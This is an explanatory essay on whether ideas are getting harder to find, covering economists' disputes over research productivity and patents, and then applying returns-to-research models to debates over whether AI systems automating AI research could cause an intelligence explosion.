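Cowen's low-hanging fruit is one explanation, and economists have a more exact version of it. Samuel Kortum modelled research as a random search in which an invention is useful only if it beats the best one so far. Charles Jones compares this to temperature records. If the climate is stable, the hundredth day of measurements has a 1 in 100 chance of being the hottest yet, and the thousandth has a 1 in 1,000 chance. Going from 100 attempts to 200 produces about 0.7 new records on average, and so does going from 1,000 to 2,000. A steady stream of records therefore requires the total number of attempts to keep doubling.

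Drug development resembles this model. A company with a new ulcer drug has to compete with every good ulcer drug already on sale, many of them cheap because their patents have expired. But trials have also become more expensive, so some of the fall in research productivity may come from regulation, as Thiel argued.

Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University proposed a different mechanism in 2009, which he called the burden of knowledge. Each generation of researchers has to learn what earlier generations discovered before it can add anything. Researchers can respond by studying for longer, or by specialising and working in larger teams. Jones found signs of both in American patent records. The age at which inventors obtained their first patent rose by about 0.6 to 0.7 years per decade, and teams grew by about 17 percent per decade. Inventors also became less likely to move between fields.

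Longer study can explain only a small part of the decline. At that rate, inventors would start their careers about five years later after eight decades, which would shorten a 35-year career by about 15 percent, while research productivity across the economy fell 41-fold. Specialisation could matter more, because people who know one narrow field may miss combinations with others. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) lists this fragmentation among the barriers to new ideas, along with longer projects and a growing aversion to risk. But the effects of specialisation are hard to measure, and larger teams may partly reflect cheaper travel and communication.

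### The dispute over disruptive science

Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in *Nature* in 2023 that papers and patents had become less disruptive, meaning that new work was less likely to make researchers stop citing earlier work. For example, scientists who cited James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on DNA had little reason to cite Linus Pauling's mistaken three-stranded model.

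Their index compares three groups of later papers:

disruptiveness = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

Here a is the number of papers that cite the work but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only the references. If the three numbers are 6, 2 and 2, the score is 0.4. A score of 1 means the work completely displaced its predecessors, and −1 means every paper that cited it also cited them. Across about 45 million papers from 1945 to 2010, the average score fell by more than 90 percent in every broad field. The average for 3.9 million patents fell by roughly 80 to 90 percent between 1980 and 2010. But the number of highly disruptive works stayed about the same. The average fell because researchers published many more ordinary ones.

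In 2024 Vincent Holst and colleagues attributed the reported decline in disruptiveness to missing data. If a database lists no references for a paper, no later paper can be counted as citing them, so the paper gets the maximum score of 1. Most of the original documents do contain references, but the database failed to record them. These faulty entries are more common among older papers, so Holst and colleagues argued that the average score fell as their share shrank. A plotting mistake had hidden the entries from the published charts.

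Park, Leahey and Funk replied that disruptiveness still declined significantly when they removed the faulty entries and used their critics' preferred data and statistical model. The errors probably exaggerated the decline but didn't cause all of it. Longer reference lists also lower the score, because an author who cites 50 works is more likely to include a predecessor than one who cites ten. The index is therefore weak support for the claim that ideas are getting harder to find. It measures how researchers cite each other, and a discovery that builds on earlier work can be as valuable as one that replaces it.

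### More patents for each research dollar

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough objection to Bloom's interpretation. Bloom and colleagues usually compare research with growth and infer from the gap that ideas have become harder to find. But the same gap would appear if companies found as many ideas as ever and got less growth from them. Fort and colleagues therefore examined the step from research to ideas separately from the step from ideas to growth, using patents to measure ideas. They matched patents to census records of American private employers from 1977 to 2021.

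Patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose to about 1.5 times their initial level by 2012–16. Among publicly traded companies, this ratio fell, as earlier economists had found. But the share of American patents that could be matched to those companies dropped from 63 to 55 percent, so studies limited to them leave out a growing part of invention.

Fort and colleagues adjusted research spending for consumer prices, which works against their own result, whereas Bloom's team adjusted for skilled wages. If skilled wages rose 1 percent a year faster than prices over 35 years, patents per researcher roughly doubled.

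They also followed individual firms over time. In the late 1970s, a 10 percent increase in a firm's research spending was associated with about 2.5 percent more patents. By 2012–16, it was associated with about 4.6 percent more. Something else, such as a promising new field, might have raised both spending and patents. But to produce the trend, that influence would have had to strengthen over four decades, which would be odd if opportunities were shrinking.

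Fort and colleagues then asked whether the average firm obtained fewer patents than its research would predict. They ran 18 tests, using different measures of patents and research, and found a clear long-term decline in only two. However, one of those two was the most direct test, which compared the number of patents with research spending, and they acknowledge that it gives some support to the idea that patents are getting harder to find.

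### Less growth from other sources

The link between patents and growth did not weaken either. In 1977–82, sales per worker grew 1.2 percentage points faster at a firm whose stock of patents grew 10 points faster. In 2012–17, the difference was 3.7 points. Fort and colleagues also divided the sales growth of patenting firms into the parts associated with patents, employment and everything else. The table shows approximate percentage growth over each five-year period, and the parts may not add up to the total because of rounding. Adding financial firms to the census inflated the total for 1987–92.

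| Period | Total growth | From patents | From employment | From everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–82 | −5 | 1 | 9 | −15 |
| 1982–87 | 12 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| 1987–92 | 27 | 2 | 6 | 19 |
| 1992–97 | 11 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 1997–2002 | 15 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 2002–07 | 10 | 3 | −1 | 8 |
| 2007–12 | −6 | 2 | −5 | −3 |
| 2012–17 | 6 | 2 | 5 | −1 |

Patents contributed to growth in every period, while growth from everything else disappeared after 2007. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may now benefit less from each other's ideas, perhaps because large companies have become better at keeping rivals out. They did not test this explanation.

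The figures from Fort and colleagues also contain evidence for Bloom and colleagues' view. Research spending roughly tripled over these four decades, yet patents contributed no more to growth in the last two periods than in the first two. Fort and colleagues use "research productivity" to mean new ideas per research dollar, while Bloom and colleagues use it to mean percentage growth per researcher.

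Both measures can be right. Suppose 10 researchers produce 50 patents a year in a country that already has 1,000. Later, 20 researchers produce 150 a year in a country with 4,000. Output per researcher has risen from 5 patents to 7.5, but the stock now grows by 3.75 percent a year instead of 5, even with twice as many researchers. Percentage growth per researcher has fallen by more than 60 percent.

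Fort and colleagues recognise this difference and reply that the national stock of patents grew faster over the period, though in bursts. Research productivity in Bloom's sense, however, would have stayed constant only if that growth rate had risen as fast as research effort.

### Patents as a measure of ideas

The objection depends on how well patents measure ideas. Companies keep many inventions secret, and patents range from worthless to extremely valuable. Changes in the law can also increase the number of patents without any increase in invention, as happened when American courts became more accepting of software patents in the 1990s. Simply counting patents per dollar does not correct for these legal changes, although the tests that compare firms within the same five years largely do.

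To account for quality, Fort and colleagues counted citations by other firms. They also counted breakthroughs, which they defined as patents whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, which draws on a 2025 version of the study, breakthroughs per research dollar had tripled since 1977. The 2026 version makes a more cautious claim, that breakthroughs per dollar surged with the personal computer and the internet, then fell steeply, but finished above their starting level.

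The breakthroughs also moved to different industries. Manufacturers' share of them fell from 73 percent in the 1970s to 12 percent in the 2010s, when information-sector firms had 37 percent. Some of this decline is reclassification, because a company that designs goods and has them made abroad no longer counts as a manufacturer. But the shift fits Thiel's contrast between bits and atoms. Ideas could have become easier to find in software and harder in energy or transport, and a national total would hide the difference.

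The stronger link between patents and sales suggests that patents have not become trivial. But a patent lets its owner exclude competitors, so it can raise the owner's sales at their expense. If that effect has grown, patents could be worth more to their owners but not to the economy. According to Asterisk, the 2025 version also found that stock market investors valued the average patent less than they used to, which could mean either that ideas had got worse or that companies found it harder to profit from good ones.

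Counts of scientific papers are an even clearer example of a measure that can mislead. Castellacci and colleagues write that papers per researcher have risen sharply, while novelty and breakthroughs have not kept up. They cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers in which researchers who used AI published about three times as many papers, while the range of topics shrank by almost 5 percent. The patent evidence is better than a count of papers because it includes measures of quality and later sales. It makes a collapse in invention per dollar unlikely, but it cannot establish that a research dollar still buys as much progress as it did in 1977.

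### Good ideas in bad markets

Critics of Bloom and colleagues also object that TFP and crop yields depend on more than ideas. In a hypothetical example from an Asterisk essay, researchers keep breeding better seeds, but farmers do not buy them because they have not heard of them or think them risky. Yields stagnate even though research is going well. The essay argues that something similar has happened across the economy. It cites work by the economist Ryan Decker and colleagues, who found that the average firm's productivity had grown as fast as before, while less productive firms gained market share. National productivity gives larger firms more weight, so this shift can slow its growth even if every firm improves at its old pace.

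This is a serious objection to the figures for the whole economy. It also fits abrupt changes in growth better than Bloom's account does, since markets can deteriorate faster than the supply of discoveries can run down. But the bias can go the other way. Charles Jones estimates that the United States used its people's talents much better after the 1950s. White men held 94 percent of jobs as doctors, lawyers and managers in 1960 and 60 percent in 2010. He estimates that better use of talent and resources, without any new technology, contributed 0.3 of the 1.3 percentage points of annual TFP growth. Without that contribution, research productivity would have fallen further.

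The objection barely affects the evidence from chips. Weak competition or cautious customers might reduce sales of a new chip, but they do not explain why doubling the number of transistors on a chip came to require 18 times as much research. Some of the research spending went on other things, such as chip design and duplicate work by rivals, but probably not enough to explain the increase.

The disagreement matters for policy because adding researchers can restore a country's growth if each discovery simply takes more work, but will achieve less than better competition would if markets prevent good ideas from spreading. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* applies the same reasoning to AI systems that do research. The group is connected to one side of the argument because it employs Nathan Goldschlag, one of Fort's co-authors.

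### Percentage growth or absolute gains

A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* accepts that ideas are getting harder to find by Bloom's standard but asks why that should be the standard. Raising a yield from 100 bushels an acre to 102 is 2 percent growth, while raising it from 200 to 202 is only 1 percent. If the same number of plant breeders achieved each gain, research productivity in Bloom's sense has halved, even though adding two bushels has not become harder in the ordinary sense.

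In *Additive Growth* (2022), the economist Thomas Philippon argued that new ideas add to productivity instead of multiplying it, so total factor productivity tends to rise by a constant amount each year and its percentage growth rate declines. On this view, a gradual fall in the growth rate is not a sign of failure, and economists are wrong to expect 2 percent growth forever.

The San Francisco Fed's averages allow a rough test of additive growth. If TFP was 100 in 1947, they imply that it was about 167 in 1973 and 239 in 2019. Between the two periods, its percentage growth rate fell by about 60 percent, while its average annual gain fell by about 40 percent, from 2.6 points to 1.6. The slowdown is therefore smaller in absolute terms but does not disappear. Additive growth also fits the 1996–2004 revival poorly, because TFP then gained about four points a year.

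Bloom's case studies give different answers under this standard:

- Crop yields rose about 1.8-fold in 40 years while research effort rose 6- to 24-fold, so the absolute gain per researcher still fell, by a factor of about 3 to 13.
- In the whole economy, TFP rose roughly 2.5-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s by Gordon's figures. A 41-fold fall in research productivity becomes a fall of about 16-fold in absolute gains per researcher.
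- The number of transistors on a chip rose about 3 million-fold. Each researcher in 2014 therefore added about 165,000 times as many transistors as one in 1971.

Whether research productivity in chips has fallen depends entirely on whether progress is measured in percentages or in absolute numbers of transistors, and the absolute measure is hard to defend. Adding a thousand transistors to a chip that had a thousand once made new products possible, but adding a thousand to a chip with a billion changes nothing for a user. The choice hardly matters for drugs, because Bloom and colleagues count new drugs directly, and a researcher now produces about a fifth as many as in 1970. Using percentages therefore explains some of the measured decline in research productivity, but most of the decline in crops, drugs and the economy as a whole remains.

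### Progress with a constant number of researchers

The figures for chips can be used to estimate how far they would have advanced without the extra researchers. Research productivity fell by about an eighth with each doubling of transistor density. If research effort had stayed at its 1971 level, the first doubling would still have taken two years, but each later one would have taken about 14 percent longer than the one before, and the eleventh nearly eight years. By 2014 chips would have gone through about ten doublings instead of more than 21. They would have held over a thousand times as many transistors as in 1971, and the number would still have been rising.

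Therefore, if ideas are getting harder to find, constant effort produces slower and slower percentage growth, but progress need not stop. Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues wrote in a 2017 magazine article, *Great Ideas Are Getting Harder to Find*, that new ideas had become more expensive but had not run out.

The same mechanism means that steady growth requires a growing research workforce. Charles Jones attributes only 0.3 percentage points of America's 2 percent annual growth in GDP per person since the 1950s to population growth, which supplies more researchers. Most of the rest came from longer schooling, more people in paid work, better use of talent and a rising share of workers in research, none of which can increase forever. Unless something replaces them, he expects growth to slow considerably. He also sees room for more researchers. Women made up only 12 percent of inventors in 2016,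 and China and India each have about as many people as the United States, Europe and Japan combined. On his assumptions, tripling the world's research effort would eventually raise incomes by about 40 percent.

The growth of the research workforce has already slowed. American research employment rose by 3.4 percent a year from 1981 to 2003 and by 2.1 percent a year from 2003 to 2018. This slowdown may have contributed to the weak productivity growth after 2004, but TFP growth fell much more sharply, from 2 percent a year to 0.4 percent. A gradual rise in the research needed to find new ideas explains why decades of extra research did not speed up growth, but it is a poor explanation for the sudden slowdowns around 1973 and 2004, or for the revival between them.

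A past decline in research productivity does not determine what comes next. Jones sketches several paths it could take from today, all with the same history up to this point. Ideas might run out, new general-purpose technologies might open up waves of new ideas, or further knowledge might start to make discovery easier.

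## Does slow past progress count against an intelligence explosion?

Several writers have taken the poor return on extra research as evidence that AI systems could not start an intelligence explosion by improving themselves. Their versions differ, but the reasoning has four steps:

1. The resources devoted to research have grown exponentially.
2. Progress has not accelerated.
3. Research on AI is research of the same kind.
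4. Therefore AI that improves itself would not make progress accelerate either.

The American record supports the first two steps. Research effort has grown many times over since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed. The third step is harder to test because people did all the research until recently.

### Huebner's count of innovations

Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy weapons centre, tried to measure progress by counting inventions. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), he took 7,198 events since the Dark Ages from a reference book on the history of science and technology, and divided the number in each year by world population. He reasoned that if technology had no limit in sight, each invention would help people make others, and innovations per person would keep rising. If there was a limit, he expected the rate to peak about halfway to it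 and then fall.

The curve he fitted to the data peaked in 1873. From the area under it, he estimated that the world had already reached 85 percent of the limit of economically feasible technology and would reach 95 percent in 2038.

Huebner acknowledged that the twentieth century produced more innovations than the nineteenth. The rate per person fell because world population grew 3.8-fold, much of it in poor countries with few inventors. As a check, he divided American patents by the American population and found a peak in 1916. But Reason's *Creative Accounting* points out that this rate, after halving by 1985, was back to 75 percent of its peak by 1999, whereas a bell curve keeps falling after its peak. The estimate of 85 percent is weaker still, because any curve that rises and then falls to zero implies a limit, whether or not one exists.

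The futurist John Smart, who like Kurzweil expected a singularity, objected that people who compile such lists of innovations can include only what they notice and have to decide what counts as one event. Huebner's source has 37 entries for space shuttle missions between 1981 and 2003, but a compiler can count the computer chip as a single invention and leave out thousands of improvements inside it. Huebner thought the shuttle entries made recent innovation look too fast, while the missing improvements would make it look too slow. A count like this therefore can't show whether technology is accelerating, and Kurzweil's timeline of major steps had the same weakness.

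Others accepted a decline but explained it differently. *A Possible Declining Trend for Worldwide Innovation* (2005), a post on the website MetaFilter, summarises a review suggesting that people lose interest in new technology as it meets more of their needs. In *A dark age of Innovation?*, Nova (2005) reports that the physicist Ted Modis expected a long, slow decline mirroring technology's rise.

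Huebner did not take the third step himself. He thought the limit might be the human brain rather than technology, and he named artificial intelligence among the inventions that could raise the rate again.

### Chollet's comparison with science

François Chollet, who created the AI programming library Keras, applied the argument to self-improving AI. In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), he wrote that the number of scientists had grown about tenfold every 50 years in the twentieth century, yet physics had advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than between 1890 and 1940. He also wrote that computers had become a million times faster since 1960, while algorithms were only a few times better. His estimate for algorithms is far too low for at least some problems, since Grötschel found a 43,000-fold improvement in algorithms for one optimisation problem over 15 years.

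To explain the pattern, Chollet simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries. Each had a random value and took a random amount of effort, both from 0 to 100. Researchers arrived one at a time, each with 100 units of effort, and chose the most valuable discoveries still available. On average, the first researcher's discoveries were worth 801 points, the second's 310 and the third's 246.

He concluded that the value of discoveries falls exponentially, and built that into a model of an AI that researches AI. Suppose its first discovery is worth 100 points, each later one is worth half as much as the one before, and the AI's speed is proportional to its total points. The total never exceeds 200, so the AI never becomes more than twice as fast as it was after its first discovery. The tenth discovery adds only about 0.2 points, and progress slows almost to nothing unless somebody gives the AI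 exponentially growing computing power.

The result depends on how quickly discoveries lose value, and the simulation is weak evidence about that. In an exponential decline, the average would fall by the same percentage each time, but it fell by 61 percent from the first researcher to the second and by 21 percent from the second to the third. Chollet also assumed a fixed pool of discoveries, which has to run out. He recognised that new fields can add to the pool, but argued that new fields also get harder to find. He accepted that progress might be exponential at first if there were enough big discoveries to make.

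In a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*, Chollet also argued that a mind's abilities depend on its body, surroundings and culture, so a better brain alone would achieve little. He argued that people with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world, and that a clever person raised alone in the jungle would not invent much. Civilisation as a whole designs AI, using books, computers and the work of countless people. In his view, this system has been improving itself for a long time without exploding, because whenever one part gets better, another part holds the system back.

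Chollet repeated the comparison with science in a later interview. He also added a note to the 2012 essay, citing a 2018 article by Patrick Collison and Michael Nielsen as supporting data.

### Yudkowsky on human science as a guide

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered the 2017 essay point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He accepted the second premise for recent science, broadly agreeing that it had advanced at a steady pace. He blamed that pace on human bureaucracies, which he did not expect to hinder a single AI system. This explanation fits computer chips badly, because competing companies had strong incentives to be efficient, yet keeping up Moore's law came to require 18 times as much research.

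Yudkowsky's better argument was that past growth in research came mostly from adding more human brains, so we can infer little from it about what would happen if the brains themselves got faster or better. A person can't copy knowledge from another brain, so every generation has to start learning from nothing. People also work together inefficiently. In 1999, for example, the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of thousands of players who discussed their moves online.

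He had examined that question in a 2013 report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which is about how much a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. Human science is a poor guide to this, because brains have hardly changed since science began, so the report uses evidence from human evolution instead. Large brains use a lot of energy, so they spread through a population only if their benefits make up for it. According to MIRI's summary, our ancestors' brains kept growing over the last few million years, so additional brain tissue must have become more valuable over time.

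That inference is uncertain. Brains could also have grown because food became easier to get, which would have made it easier to meet their energy needs. And natural selection favors traits that leave more descendants, whether or not they improve intelligence. The comparison between humans and chimpanzees is still a good answer to Chollet's claim that a better brain alone achieves little, since a fairly small biological difference eventually allowed humans to build rockets. But that took hundreds of thousands of years, and most of the progress came from accumulated culture, as Chollet would expect.

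Yudkowsky also cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that surpassed all human knowledge of the board game Go after three days of playing against itself. It shows that a machine need not repeat the slow history of human learning. But a game of Go takes little computing power, so a computer can play millions of them, and the rules always determine who won. An AI researcher has to train new systems to find out whether an idea works, which takes time and expensive chips.

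He allowed for such delays in a thought experiment about AI researchers whose brains ran 1,000 times faster. Their computers would run no faster, so he guessed that progress might speed up only 50-fold. Chollet's claim that brains were never an important bottleneck implies that such researchers would make no difference, which is hard to believe.

Yudkowsky's other reply was that world GDP growth refutes the idea that self-improving systems advance only linearly. GDP has grown exponentially, but exponential growth is not an explosion. He had coined the term "seed AI" in 1998 for a program that starts a cycle of self-improvement, but by 2017 he treated self-improvement as only one of several ways AI might gain ability quickly.

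### Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis

The philosopher David Thorstad of Vanderbilt University gave the most careful version of the argument in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He defines the hypothesis as the claim that the intelligence of AI systems will grow at an accelerating rate until they are vastly more intelligent than people, typically by several orders of magnitude. That requires very fast growth. A thousandfold increase would take almost 350 years at 2 percent a year, and 20 years even if intelligence doubled every two years.

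Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt:

- Such a claim is extraordinary, so it needs unusually strong evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find. The number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research fell from over 40 in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s, after inflation.
- One slow step can hold back a whole process. If nine tenths of a program's work became instantaneous and the rest stayed the same, the program would run only ten times faster.
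- Growth eventually meets physical limits, such as the size of atoms and the supply of energy.
- Intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. Exponential increases in computing have brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather forecasting and protein folding.

The evidence from chess and Go is weaker than it looks, because it depends on the scale used to measure progress. Elo ratings are logarithmic: a player 400 points ahead of an opponent has an expected score ten times as high. If a program gains 400 points every few years, its rating rises linearly while its odds against a fixed opponent rise exponentially. A post from CITP, Princeton's technology policy centre, also uses chess to argue that better machines might bring only linear gains in the ability to design machines, but it concedes that nobody knows whether designing machines resembles chess in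 this way.

Thorstad's second reason is the strongest, and he uses it to defend the third premise. He compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. An AI researcher may have a better memory than a person, but it fishes in the same pond, because "fishing-out is a feature of problems, not agents". This point also helps him answer the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who cited the regular doubling of computing power as evidence that constant effort could sustain exponential improvement. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, Thorstad replies that keeping up the pace took ever more design effort.

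The comparison leaves out how many people are fishing. If the catch paid for more boats, the total catch could rise for a long time even as the remaining fish became harder to find. Likewise, if each improvement in AI adds enough research, progress can accelerate even though each discovery is harder than the last. Thorstad notes that many models of an intelligence explosion already include diminishing research productivity, so diminishing productivity alone does not refute them.

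Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought and a co-author replied in *Rebooting the Singularity* (2025). They distinguish a strong version of the singularity hypothesis from a weak one, which they argue is much easier to support and almost as worrying for safety. They also offer evidence and a mathematical model in support of fast growth. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly argues that the most extreme scenarios are very unlikely, but that AI could still improve itself enough within a short time to matter for safety.

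Thorstad had not changed his mind by October 2025, when he said in Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad* that the weak version is an entirely different claim and that its supporters are backing away from what earlier writers said. He acknowledged that some critics had answered him with models. He has a fair point about the label, since writers such as Chalmers did describe machines far beyond human ability. But his objections count much less against the weaker claim. Even if one slow step limited the speed-up to tenfold, ten years of AI progress could still happen in one.

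### When more people meant more ideas

Thorstad warns that accelerating growth often levels off, citing world population as his example. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues fitted a curve to past population figures and found that it went to infinity in 2026. The population this year is about 8.3 billion. Other writers have drawn almost the opposite lesson from the same history, because we know why growth levelled off.

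The economist Michael Kremer explained the earlier acceleration in a 1993 paper that covers a million years. In his model, a larger population produces more ideas, since each person has some chance of inventing something that everyone else can copy. For most of history, better techniques then led to more food, which allowed more people to survive. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord reports Kremer's finding that the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size, so a population twice as large grew by about twice the percentage each year.

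Suppose a population of 100 million grows by 0.1 percent a year, and the growth rate doubles each time the population does. The first doubling takes about 700 years, the second 350, the third 175, and the whole series adds up to about 1,400 years. This follows the same pattern as Chalmers's example of machines that design faster machines, except that people do the inventing.

Kremer also compared regions that rising seas separated at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, the Old World, with the most people, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. This fits the model, but the comparison covers only a few regions, and Europe and Asia also had more plants and animals suitable for farming. Estimates of ancient populations are also rough, so a few separate periods of exponential growth might fit the record about as well as one smooth acceleration.

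The process stopped when richer people began to have fewer children. According to the figures Huebner used, world population growth peaked in 1963. Technology still made people richer, but higher incomes no longer led to more people and therefore more inventors.

In the April 2019 essay "1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled", the blogger Scott Alexander argues that the world had been heading towards a singularity for thousands of years, and that slower population growth prevented it. AI could restore the feedback loop between economic growth and research because money could then buy more researchers. A richer economy could build more chips and run more AI researchers on them, and their discoveries would make it richer still.

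Governments and companies already spent money on research, but they had to hire people away from other work or pay to educate them, and the supply of capable people grew slowly. Factories can make chips without waiting the 25 years it takes a person to grow up and finish a doctorate.

If Kremer and Alexander are right, slow growth since 1970 is what we would expect after the loop broke, so it is weak evidence about a world in which AI repairs the loop. Their account does not show that the repair would work. Population growth stopped accelerating because one link failed, and a loop that runs through AI has several links that could fail, including the supply of chips, electricity and time for experiments. But the failure of the 1960 forecast does not rule out a long period of acceleration before one of them does. Ord argues that a model that goes to infinity can describe part of a process well,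 even though something has to stop the process before it gets there.

### The premise in dispute

Most of the disagreement is about the third premise, that AI research is research of the same kind. Yudkowsky accepts that recent science has been slow, and Thorstad's opponents accept that ideas get harder to find. The premise makes one claim about discoveries and another about researchers, and there is much better evidence for the claim about discoveries.

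Discoveries in AI probably get harder as the easy ones run out. The history of computer chips suggests this, and nobody has given a convincing reason why AI should be an exception. Thorstad is right that replacing human researchers with machines would not change this.

But if AI systems did the research, the number of researchers would no longer depend mainly on how many people a country could train. If a new method halves the computing power needed to run an AI researcher, the same chips can run twice as many. Raising wheat yields or shrinking transistors didn't multiply the researchers in this way, although better computers did help the engineers with their work. We can't tell from the past fall in research productivity whether research effort that grows with each discovery would outpace the rising difficulty of making new ones; that depends on the returns to research.

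Past progress is a better guide as long as people remain essential to the research. If AI systems write the code and run the experiments but people still have to choose the problems and judge the results, the number of capable people continues to limit progress, much as it did in the research that Chollet and Thorstad describe.

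## How returns to research decide whether AI progress speeds up

In 1995 Charles Jones published an equation that weighs a growing number of researchers against the growing difficulty of making discoveries. Economists now use it to work out when AI systems that do AI research would make progress accelerate. Most focus on software, meaning algorithms, training data and code, because a company can use an improved program for research almost at once, whereas better chips take years to design and manufacture. An acceleration that better software sustains without any increase in the stock of chips is called a software intelligence explosion.

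### Jones's equation with human researchers

Jones's equation is

improvement in A per year = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

- A is the level of technology and L is the number of researchers.
- δ (delta) is a constant for how much each researcher achieves.
- λ (lambda) describes how well researchers' efforts add up. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.5, they make only 41 percent more, because they duplicate each other's work.
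- β (beta) describes how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of A halves the percentage growth that the same researchers can achieve. If β is 2, it cuts that growth to a quarter.

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ × L^λ / A^β

With a fixed number of researchers, A^β rises as technology improves, so growth slows. It stays steady only if L^λ rises as fast as A^β. If the number of researchers grows by n percent a year, this happens when

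growth rate of A = λ × n / β

If the number of researchers grows by 4 percent a year, λ is 1 and β is 3.1, technology improves by 1.3 percent a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimates that worldwide research effort grows by less than 5 percent a year.

The same formula can be used to measure λ/β, the returns ratio. When growth is steady, the ratio equals the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort, which is the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of effort. Based on figures from Bloom and colleagues, transistors per chip doubled more than 21 times between 1971 and 2014 while research effort doubled just over four times, so the ratio is about 5. If λ is 1, β is about 0.2. In the American economy since the 1930s, total factor productivity (TFP) doubled about 1.3 times while research effort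 doubled 4.5 times, so the ratio is about 0.3. With λ again at 1, β is a little over 3, though this is a rough estimate because growth was not steady.

### When AI does the research

Suppose that AI systems can do everything human AI researchers do, and let A stand for the efficiency of AI software. Since more efficient software lets the same chips run proportionally more AI researchers, their number is C × A, where C is computing power, and the growth rate becomes

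growth rate of A = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of A now doubles the number of researchers, which multiplies progress by 2^λ, but it also makes further gains harder, which divides progress by 2^β. With computing power fixed, growth speeds up only if λ is greater than β, meaning the returns ratio λ/β exceeds 1.

The table shows how long each doubling takes if λ is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months.

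| | People do the research, β = 0.5 | AI does it, β = 0.5 | AI does it, β = 1 | AI does it, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 17 months | 8.5 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Third doubling | 24 months | 6 months | 12 months | 48 months |
| Fourth doubling | 34 months | 4.2 months | 12 months | 96 months |
| First ten doublings together | 75 years | 3.3 years | 10 years | 1,023 years |

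Ideas get harder to find at the same rate in the first two columns. Progress slows in the column with human researchers because their number stays fixed, and accelerates in the column with AI researchers because their number grows with every discovery.

When AI does the research and β is 0.5, A would in theory double infinitely many times within about 41 months. If β is 2, progress keeps slowing even with research fully automated, unless companies keep adding chips.

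The ratio of λ to β determines whether growth accelerates, but the difference between them determines how quickly. The ratio is 2 both when λ is 1 and β is 0.5 and when λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25. In the first case, each doubling takes 71 percent as long as the one before, and the whole series takes about 41 months. In the second, each doubling takes 84 percent as long as the one before, and the series takes about 75 months.

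### Estimates for AI software

Researchers estimate the ratio for AI by comparing gains in software efficiency with growth in research effort. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, estimated it for three areas of AI research in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made an earlier estimate in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), and Davidson and Tom Houlden made another in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) compares these estimates with a new one and with one that Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho published in 2024.

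| Source | Evidence | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Doubling times of software efficiency | none | 1–4 |
| Tadepalli | Recent AI models and laboratory staff | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

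Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below it. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use a simpler method and get about 1, because training efficiency, the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments have each roughly tripled every year. Returns to research in AI software are therefore far higher than in the economy as a whole and well below those in computer chips. They are also close enough to 1 that a small error in the estimate could change the conclusion about whether AI progress speeds up.

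If the higher estimates are right, AI progress would accelerate quickly. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) average Ho and Whitfill's results to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, which means each doubling takes 76 percent as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress would be ten times faster than its current pace within about 17 months of full automation.

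A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, however. It means that twice as many researchers would make 2.6 times as much progress, whereas economists normally expect researchers to duplicate some of each other's work and assume that λ is no more than 1. Setting λ to 1 while keeping the same returns ratio lengthens the 17 months to about 23. That is still very fast, so the forecast depends much more on whether the ratio exceeds 1 than on the value of λ.

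Davidson and Houlden also allowed for limits to how far software can improve. In a summary of their paper, they guessed there was about a 60 percent chance that more than three years' worth of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that more than ten years' worth would. These are judgements informed by a model with many uncertain inputs.

A 2026 paper by Davidson, Basil Halperin, Houlden and Anton Korinek considers several technologies that each speed up research in the others. As Cunningham and colleagues explain, the contributions of the feedback loops add up. AI progress could therefore accelerate even with a software ratio below 1, if better AI also brought in enough money for more chips and data. But that process would be slower, because chips take time to build.

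### Problems with the data

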